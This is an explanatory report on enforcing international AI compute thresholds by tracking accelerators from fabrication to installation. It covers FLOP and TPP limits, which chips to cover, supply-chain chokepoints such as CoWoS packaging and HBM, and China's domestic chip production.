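# Tracking AI chips from fabrication to installation to enforce a compute threshold

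## What a compute threshold is and how an AI chip reaches a data centre

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word refers both to the hardware and to the number of arithmetic operations it performs. A compute threshold is a limit on how much compute anyone may use, or gather in one place, without permission or monitoring. The European Union has one in law, and researchers have proposed stricter ones for a future agreement among states. Any such limit depends on knowing where the hardware is. For the largest AI systems, the hardware consists almost entirely of AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Data centres use them by the thousand. One way to enforce a threshold is therefore to track each accelerator from the factory to an approved data centre. This approach assumes that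 few enough firms make the chips for inspectors to watch them all, and that tracking will still work if the threshold has to be lowered.

### Why regulators count operations

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, and measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an older accelerator that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the compute of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the A100's full speed, which real training runs do not reach, that total takes about 53,000 chips for a week, or about 1,000 chips for a year. Because a smaller cluster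 can cross the threshold by running for longer, some proposals also limit the total FLOP/s of a group of chips, however the owner uses them.

The operation count is a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. In training, developers run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. More parameters and more data mean more operations. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and the remaining error, called loss. Lower loss tends to come with greater ability at useful tasks, and greater ability tends to come with more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler set out this reasoning but concede that every step in it is loose, and they call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly, and harm also depends on who wants to misuse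 a model and how well society can defend itself.

They still prefer training compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model or the data. Tests of what a model can do require a trained model. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that such tests cannot catch failures nobody has thought of, and would use them only to adjust the threshold over time.

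Recent evidence on training compute as a proxy for capability is mixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90 per cent of differences in performance. Across all the models it explained 32 per cent, and much of the rest was due to the developer's own techniques or to peculiarities of single models. Over that period, the smallest training run a major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score shrank about fifty-fold. Compute seems to be a decent guide to which model will be the most capable, but a poor guide to whether a particular small model is harmless. A threshold meant to keep a given ability out of reach therefore has to be lowered as methods improve.

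*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, partly because it does not measure how widely people use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU threshold does not cover inference, the running of a finished model, although some abilities emerge only in use. This objection applies less to controls on chips than to controls on training runs, since the same chips can usually handle both training and inference.

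### The three tasks of enforcement

Thresholds so far have relied on what developers choose to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States (whose order has since lapsed), and finds that none has an independent technical way to check the reported figures or confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Self-reporting may be enough for companies with a reputation to lose, but it is unlikely to satisfy two governments that suspect each other of cheating.

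Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever someone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks for inspectors. The first is to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, for instance by running a forbidden training job on declared chips. The second is to ensure that every newly made chip ends up in a monitored facility. The third is to find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared.

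If no new chips can be diverted, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for hidden capacity can be done at the start of the agreement. Otherwise, the search has to continue indefinitely. Monitoring of declared facilities, however strict, covers only the chips that someone has brought into them.

Chip tracking is meant to keep new chips inside the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten combine it with transfer controls, under which regulators by default refuse any transfer outside the regime, and with a halt to production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They expect this combination to be technically sufficient today, and they expect tracking and transfer controls to hold up better than the search for hidden capacity as the threshold falls. However, they consider only accelerators, set aside legal and commercial obstacles, and describe the solutions for new chips as "not yet finalized".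 They compare eight proposals, four of which specify a ceiling for training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. These proposals focus more on what happens inside monitored facilities than on how chips get there.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. The four leading American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Outside firms help some of them. Epoch AI names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner, and Marvell and Alchip as partners of Amazon. All four designers depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their chips.

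In wafer fabrication, TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A finished wafer carries many copies of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Factories that make AI chips also make many other chips, including advanced ones for phones and PCs that compete for the same capacity.

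TSMC or a specialist testing contractor then carries out the wafer test, touching each die with fine probes while it is still part of the wafer and recording which dies work. TSMC or a packaging contractor cuts the wafer into separate dies and discards the ones that failed.

A logic die on its own is of little use for AI, because it needs a great deal of data at high speed. The data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC joins the two in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring that keeps the connections short. According to Epoch AI, ordinary packaging cannot fit enough of these connections. Someone who stole bare logic dies would therefore still need HBM and access to a suitable packaging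 line, both of which are scarce, before the dies could be used for frontier AI.

This stage produces an accelerator. A packaging firm or testing contractor runs it under power in a final test to remove faulty units and sort the rest by performance. Contract electronics manufacturers mount the accelerators on circuit boards and build several of them into a server, together with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. The server maker or a distributor sends the servers to the buyer by freight carrier, sometimes through resellers. The data-centre operator's technicians then install the servers in racks and connect them to electricity, cooling and the network.

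The unit to be counted changes from wafer to die to package to server, and the company holding it also changes several times. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, calls for secure and verifiable transport between all these steps. The most recent holder would be responsible for any missing wafer or die, and each chip's identifier would be added to a directory of owners once it arrived. Shavit considered the steps after fabrication the weak point because the facilities that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the factories that make them. That concern is reasonable for packaging in general, but for frontier accelerators it applies less to packaging, because TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging, and more to the testing and assembly before and after it.

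### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Inspectors could instead look for the data centres. The biggest are easy to spot because they use a lot of power and have conspicuous cooling equipment. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips, mainly because a developer can split one training run across several sites. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres. A state that wanted 100,000 H100s for a forbidden run could put 5,000 in each of twenty buildings, and a government could afford this even if it raised the cost of the run by 30 per cent.

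A site of that size is easy to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and that some 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Chips were also delivering about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, so the same computing capacity would need less electricity with each generation. Most data centres are also irrelevant to the threshold. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80 per cent of the industry's power went to work other than AI, and some data centres run classified government networks that states would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would still have to count the AI chips.

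AI chips depend on fewer than twenty fabrication plants, according to Scher and Thiergart. This makes it far easier to count new chips at those plants than to look for them later among tens of thousands of data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report Epoch AI figures in which research into ownership accounted for far more chips than a catalogue of large data centres did. The catalogue, which Epoch AI compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Ownership research linked 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to a named company. The comparison somewhat favours ownership research, because the catalogue includes only the largest sites and knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is.

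Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement would benefit from both tracking chips and searching for data centres, and that watching data centres may be enough where the possible cheat is a domestic company rather than a state. Tracking from the factory also comes too late for the millions of chips already sold. Distributed training complicates chip tracking as well as the search for buildings. If a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips matters, then so does losing track of one in every four thousand chips in today's stock.

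### Export controls and agreements among states

Some tracking already happens for a more limited purpose. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and certain other countries, and US officials want to know whether exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

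On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. No law yet requires such measures. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, meaning movement to an unauthorised user or place. The Act was still being negotiated as part of the annual US defence bill in mid-November, when *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticised its long deadlines.

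An agreement among states would require much more than export controls do. An export-control officer wants to know whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and can ignore chips that never leave the country. Inspectors under an agreement would have to account for all covered chips, including those in the United States and in governments' own projects, and convince rivals that their count was accurate. Shavit notes that a domestic regulator can demand records from a company and penalise it, whereas states have to consent to inspection, as Russia did when it let American inspectors check its missiles at random under the START treaties. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

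Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that methods for checking compliance with American export rules could also help monitor future international agreements. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted such an agreement, which includes supply-chain tracking. It remains a proposal, and no group of states operates a complete tracking regime.

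## Setting the threshold and deciding which chips to track

The parties to an agreement have to settle two numbers before inspectors can start tracking chips. One is the amount of compute that nobody may use or gather without permission. The other is the performance above which an AI accelerator becomes a covered chip, which must be tracked. Inspectors can lose sight of thousands of chips without much harm if the compute threshold is high, but when it is low, a few missing servers matter, and so does the choice of which chips to leave out.

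### Operations, speed or chips in one place

A limit on total operations (FLOP) best fits the purpose of such an agreement, which is to stop anyone from training a model above a certain scale, but it is also the hardest limit to check. An inspector has to know how many chips were used to train the model, for how long, how heavily and in which number format. The inspector also has to count earlier training of the same model, since a developer could otherwise stop just under the limit and continue later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, therefore defines training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a model after its main training.

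A limit on speed (FLOP/s) requires less information than a limit on total operations. The inspector needs to know the type and number of chips, their rated speed and the connections between them, but doesn't need a record of their past use. The weakness is that researchers could respond by running their hardware for longer, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out in its examination of caps on operations and hardware.

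Counting the chips in one place is even simpler, but it requires a common unit and a definition of "place". Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which expresses any set of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. They would allow clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are at the same site, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so private computer owners should not exceed the limit by accident.

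The speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips also affects how much training a cluster can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using these measures only for secondary checks, because they vary too much between systems to give a clear trigger.

Some proposals combine a limit on operations, which defines the forbidden act, with a much lower limit on unmonitored hardware, which makes the act very slow to carry out in secret. Chip tracking relies mainly on the hardware limit, because a factory can record what type of chip it ships but not how many operations the chip will perform over its life.

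### The values in the proposals

Four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set specific thresholds. Two were mentioned above, and the others are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a book-length essay.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP/s) | Licensing, monitoring or reporting from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of older models) | – | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of more than 16 H100s (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
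| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

These entries are not all directly comparable. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and as a trigger for closer scrutiny, so it is doubtful that they intend it as a ban. Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the compute that goes into a model's output, including the compute for running the model. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs, not to the size of a data centre, which could serve many separate systems at once.

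Even so, the strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, which reflects a disagreement about what a limit can achieve. Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, the limit should be below the compute used to train the best models of the day. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025. Aguirre sets his initial limit above the compute used in any training run at the time of writing. He concedes that such a limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low, and relies on legal liability and licensing for systems below it.

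*Taking control* (2023) already recommended a global cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, which was then roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, according to Scher and colleagues, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. An agreement cannot recall those models, but the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would at least stop people from modifying them on a large scale.

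### From operations to chips and days

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In real training it spends part of its time waiting for data, so a fair assumption is 40 per cent of that speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives:

chip-days = total FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

For 10²⁴ FLOP the answer is about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach each limit.

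| Limit | Chip-days | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 50 years | 290 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 million | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with five years in the table. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. They call those settings realistic but optimistic, and describe a two-year run as "somewhat impractical". That may be true for a company in a competitive market, but a patient government might accept the wait. It could also shorten the run by combining several small clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips would need about six months at the table's rate and ten weeks at Scher and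 colleagues' rate. The draft forbids owners to split up a stockpile or rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would still have to detect violations.

The same arithmetic gives the number of chips a tracking system can lose before someone could use them to finish a forbidden run within a year. That number is about 79,000 H100s if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, 790 if it is 10²⁵ and 79 if it is 10²⁴. Smugglers would have to divert chips on an industrial scale to break the loosest limit, but ten eight-chip servers would be enough to break the strictest, and fewer would be needed with newer chips.

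### Measuring a single chip

Inspectors need a way to convert other chips into H100s. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), and Scher and colleagues adopt the same formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip performs, in trillions per second. Each combines a multiplication and an addition, hence the factor of two. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length halves, so the TPP stays about the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different bit length. The formula also ignores sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise double the speed.

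TPP can be added across chips. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184, and a limit of 12,000,000 TPP in a November 2026 US rule is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Laboratories can also test a chip's TPP. In January 2026, the US government began requiring outside laboratories to confirm that certain chips do not exceed their reported performance, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay.

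A definition based on TPP alone has gaps, and regulators have used or considered three additional criteria. The first is a minimum performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres (about 19 for an H100). This covers small chips that are each below the TPP limit but that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. The second is a memory limit, which covers chips that calculate slowly but can hold large models. The third is whether the manufacturer designed or advertised the chip for data centres. This exempts gaming cards, but buyers can use a chip for purposes the manufacturer did not intend.

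### Chips that stay just under the limit

Manufacturers can design chips to fall below a known threshold. The American export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that combined high processing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the link speed of its A100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Both new chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals, so Chinese developers lost little beyond some efficiency in large clusters.

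In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed and relied on TPP and performance density, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was below the new limits. Its TPP was 2,368, against a relevant limit of 2,400, and its density was 2.9, against a limit of 3.2 for chips of that size. It also had full-speed links and 96 gigabytes of fast memory, more than the H100. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, which the H20 did well. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 because of its memory and link speeds, and some months later it began to grant such licences.

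An agreement among states would face the same problem, with governments as well as companies looking for gaps. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have restricted the H20 more effectively, because it limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A limit on TPP alone would allow a cluster of 106 H20s, but the memory limit allows only 13. American regulators took a year to close the gap that allowed exports of the A800. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the leading states would have to approve the change.

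The draft is weaker on the definition of an AI chip. It covers chips designed mainly for AI and any other hardware that people can "effectively" repurpose. Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and prefer to judge the total capacity of a cluster. That works for an inspector in a data centre, but an inspector in a factory sees one product at a time and needs a list of chip models to track, which the draft leaves to a later annex. The safest course is probably to use both a list of chips to track and a broader limit on how much computing capacity an owner may gather from hardware of any kind.

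### Chips outside the definition

Most proposals leave out phones, laptops, gaming cards, ordinary processors and old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only accelerators and leave open whether anyone could break an agreement using consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. They are optimistic partly because they exclude older and general-purpose chips, which lack the built-in security features that would help inspectors check what a declared chip is doing. Scher and colleagues also exclude chips by age, considering only those made with the 28-nanometre manufacturing process or later, which still includes more than a decade of production.

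Consumer devices are left out mainly because they are numerous, private and individually weak. The 2026 essay on chip regulation defends a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly control AI chips. By Plan A's estimate, a cheat would need 5–10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train a single frontier model. No government could recruit that many devices in secret. Slow connections and small memories waste much of the devices' nominal computing power. The largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even though it used dedicated AI chips.

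The estimate is less reassuring for a strict threshold. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was already 10 to 100 times below the 2025 frontier, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. If the estimate is scaled down in proportion, breaking that limit would take 1 per cent or less of the world's devices.

Gaming cards are a more serious gap than phones. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's, so 48 of them match the processing performance of 16 H100s. Each has far less memory and slower links than an H100, which makes the cards poor substitutes in large training runs, but anyone can buy them in shops. Scher and colleagues' cluster limit would apply to a room full of these cards, but nobody would have tracked them from the factory, so inspectors would have to find the room by other means.

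Supporters of these exclusions accept that they may not last. Aguirre relies on the current gap between AI chips and consumer hardware, but warns that the two could overlap as AI needs less hardware for the same performance. Under Plan A, governments would act if production of consumer devices were on course to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. They would cap production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. The plan does not include tracking individual laptops.

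### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

All these numbers rely on training compute as a proxy for danger, and even Aguirre, who supports a limit, calls it very imperfect. The most damaging objection to a hardware regime is that people can improve AI without much hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* calculated how many past improvements in AI methods needed less compute than various caps would allow, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The threshold would therefore have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues agree and would also ban research that advances frontier AI, allowing monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. Without such a ban, the pace of research would determine how long chip tracking could delay dangerous AI.

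Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they see no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before training. Perplexity could be used to assess finished models. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better, and developers calculate it from the loss. A model with a perplexity of eight predicts the next piece of text about as well as a guess among eight equally likely options.

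A developer could, however, stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more capable model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. Compute limits have a similar weakness if they count only the first stage of training, which is one reason to count all stages.

The rule for which chips to record has to use properties that an inspector can establish at the factory, which are processing speed, memory and links. A chip leaves the packaging line years before anyone knows what it will train, so even a perfect measure of model capability would not help the inspector choose. An inspector can measure perplexity, for example, only after someone has trained a model and handed it over, which a government with a secret project will not do.

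Capability tests can still help set the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving new models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model used. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are still imprecise.

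## Finding the factories that have to be monitored

Once the parties have agreed which chips to track, inspectors need to know which plants can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue for chip tracking on the grounds that few such plants exist. Production figures support this claim for chips that American companies design, but China is building its own supply chain, and its largest AI chip company aims to produce hundreds of thousands of accelerators in 2026.

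### How few firms make each part

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators. Epoch AI used chip sales and specifications to estimate how much of the world's chipmaking capacity Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. The four companies used more than 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90 per cent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers, meaning those made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

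Analysts estimate that TSMC produces about 90 per cent of that logic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a range of 85 to 95 per cent because the estimate may include an older process. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants, according to the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligent AI. Some newer chips, such as Google's seventh-generation TPU, use the 3-nanometre process, so the plants that run it have to be monitored too.

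TSMC also controls nearly all CoWoS capacity, at a handful of sites. It does not publish its capacity, but industry analysts estimate that it could process 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. They expect 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026.

SK Hynix accounted for 62 per cent of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron for 21 per cent and Samsung for 17 per cent, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Memory is also the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI found that it made up about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025, because each new generation of chips carries more of it.

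ASML sells few EUV lithography machines. *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, lists 48 sold in 2025 and 44 in 2024. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard machines. It planned to increase that by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into a similar increase for 2028.

### Which steps to monitor first

A production step is suitable for monitoring if few plants carry it out, chipmakers cannot do without it, and most of its output goes into AI chips. Inspectors also need another company's records to compare with the plant's own, since a plant that diverts chips will probably falsify its count.

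| Rank | Step | Sites | Share of output used for AI | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CoWoS packaging | A handful, one firm | Over 90% | HBM deliveries, logic dies, chip designers' orders |
| 2 | HBM | Several, three firms | Over 90% | Stacks received by packaging plants |
| 3 | Advanced logic | Two or three for the 5-nanometre process, more for 3-nanometre | About 12% | Chip designers' orders, dies received for packaging |
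| 4 | EUV machines | One firm | No fixed share, since the machines also make other chips | Optics deliveries, fabs' equipment lists |
| 5 | Chip design | Offices only | High, but no physical output | Fabs' and packaging plants' deliveries |

Packaging plants are the first priority for monitoring because they join logic dies and memory from different companies. An Nvidia B200 carries eight HBM stacks, so a plant that reports 10,000 finished B200s should have used 80,000 stacks, plus those lost in failed units. To hide a thousand accelerators, the plant would need false records from a memory maker in addition to falsifying its own, or an undeclared source of memory.

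HBM meets the same tests almost as well, but it ranks second because buyers can store it and some AI chips work without it. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 per cent of the world's HBM supply did not go to the four big American designers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM at the time, ahead of new US export controls, which would explain much of that share. The American company Groq has built AI chips that use only memory on the logic die, and inspectors watching HBM deliveries would miss such chips.

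Advanced logic is harder to monitor because seven out of eight wafers are for chips other than AI chips. Inspectors would have to work inside plants that make phone processors for companies with no interest in the agreement. They cannot skip these plants, because dies that disappear before packaging would never show up in the packaging plant's records. *If Anyone Builds It* says accelerators are easy to tell apart from other chips because they have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Only the circuits would help inspectors in a fab, since TSMC adds the memory later. The notes suggest starting with HBM, logic fabrication and all later steps, along with inputs such as EUV machines.

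Chip design ranks last because designers don't handle most of the physical production, but their records are still useful. Nvidia knows how many dies it ordered and how many accelerators it received, and inspectors can compare both numbers with TSMC's.

Public estimates are too rough to replace these records. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI put TSMC's output of 3-nanometre wafers at 244,000, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put it at about 215,000. Epoch AI considers the two estimates broadly consistent, which is good enough for studying the industry, but they differ by about 29,000 wafers. A wafer holds dozens of accelerator dies, so if just 1 per cent of those 29,000 wafers carried such dies, they would yield thousands of chips, when 79 H100s are enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year.

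### Samsung, Intel and new plants outside Taiwan

TSMC's competitors can also make advanced logic, though their market share is small. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make a future AI chip for Tesla at its new plant in Texas. Intel began volume production with its most advanced process in Arizona later that year, and its own packaging method, EMIB, can connect logic dies to HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). If that changes, inspectors will have to add Intel's packaging lines to their list.

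TSMC's production is spreading beyond Taiwan. In October 2025, TSMC and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made at TSMC's plant in Arizona. At that time, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, a packaging contractor, began building a plant in Arizona the same month and planned to start production in 2028. Every new site needs its own inspectors, and shipping wafers across the Pacific between two stages of production gives thieves another opportunity to steal them.

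These changes make monitoring more expensive but don't undermine it. Even if Samsung and Intel doubled their output, inspectors would deal with three large companies in countries that are allies or close partners of the United States, and all three would still buy their EUV machines from ASML.

Epoch AI's data also omit chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, several smaller American companies, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Monitoring at TSMC's plants would still cover any chips made there for the American designers, but not chips made at a Chinese fab.

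### China's own supply chain

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no access to EUV machines because the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019. It instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each wafer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and wasteful. Industry insiders believe only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). In the same article, David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have.

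SMIC can still make AI chips in large numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR accelerators in 2026, with full-scale shipments starting in the second half of the year. Huawei says the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100, so the target amounts to about 380,000 H100-equivalents.

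Another estimate is of the same order. In February 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discussed US licences that might let China buy almost a million Nvidia H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Tang and Tran expected Chinese fabs to make that year, which implies fewer than 500,000. Both estimates are forecasts, and actual production could be well below them if yields stay low or memory runs short.

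Figures for wafers are just as uncertain. China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month early in 2026 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). In 2025, about 400,000 wafers, or 33,000 a month, were enough for all four big American designers. That was 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic. A Chinese wafer yields far fewer and weaker AI chips, and phones need some of the wafers too. Still, if China meets its target, it will have enough wafers for several times its present output of accelerators, and memory and packaging will limit production more than wafers do.

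CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary computer memory, is trying to make HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT might produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's best chips at the time. Huawei has announced that its 950PR chip will use HBM that Huawei designed, so inspectors would also have to find out which plant makes that memory. Any estimate of AI chip output based on Chinese memory production will be too low at least until the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out.

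China is also developing EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for the first chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Working EUV machines would remove the main technical barrier keeping Chinese fabs behind TSMC.

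For now, China's chain is about as concentrated as the one around TSMC. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 companies that all depend on the same scarce production lines. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on a Chinese business site and a weaker source than a company filing, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43 per cent and Cambricon's at 11 per cent. But the number of plants is growing as other chipmakers, including several with links to Huawei, start or expand advanced production. Tom's Hardware also mentions two new plants for Huawei alone. It is unclear who owns these plants, so an inspector wouldn't know whose records to ask for.

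### With and without China

If China stays outside the agreement, chip tracking cannot enforce even the loosest proposed limit worldwide. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 79,000 H100s for a year, or about 156,000 of Huawei's 950PRs, which is a fifth of Huawei's production target for 2026. Tracking at TSMC would still restrict every country without its own supply of chips, and it would keep China from adding diverted American chips to its domestic production. But export controls are meant to do the same things, and an American government that accepted a limit on its own companies would want more in return.

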